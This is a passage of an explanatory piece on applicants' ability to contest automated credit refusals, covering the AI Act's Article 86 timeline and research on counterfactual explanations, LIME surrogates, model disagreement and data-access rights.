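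It is uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply to credit decisions. The Act's general application date stayed at 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. But an amending law postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is not in the chapter that contains those rules, which suggests that it already applies. But it applies only if a system counts as high-risk, so applicants may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

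### Would a fuller explanation overturn the refusal?

Even an explanation that includes the switch may not help the applicant contest the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues judge a refusal by the lender's own standard. If the lender means to approve everyone whose chance of repaying is above some threshold, the refusal is wrong when the applicant's true chance, given their features, is above it. Learning that an otherwise identical applicant with x6 = 0 would get the loan doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. Such a jump can be justified even if it looks arbitrary. For example, a bank may lend to an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise similar 17-year-old because they differ in legal capacity.

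A LIME coefficient with the wrong sign proves even less, since it can show only that the model is wrong somewhere nearby. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this only for surrogates that fit closely, with a mean squared error smaller than the variance that the feature's term produces. Most models are wrong somewhere, so the wrong sign reveals little about this applicant.

Disagreement between equally good models is stronger evidence. Suppose the lender could have justified using any of ten models equally well, and seven would refuse the applicant while three would approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least three of the ten models are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues treat this share, three in ten, as a minimum estimate of the risk of error. The disagreement gives the applicant a reason to demand a review, although it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong.

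Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend that applicants be allowed to see their recorded data and try a limited number of other values in the model. If a clerical error had made an applicant's x6 negative, one query with the correct value would show that the model approves the application, whatever weight the explanation gave x6. Companies may object that this access could expose commercial secrets, but the researchers say that the GDPR arguably already supports it and that explanations alone don't satisfy the right to contest. The Court of Justice also treated the right to check one's data as separate from the right to an explanation.

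Even if the explanation named the switch, the applicant would still need more information. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a woman whose lender cites "insufficient credit history", but who can't check whether the assessment was accurate or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that if an employee made the final decision after seeing the model's recommendation, the applicant would also need to know how the employee used it.
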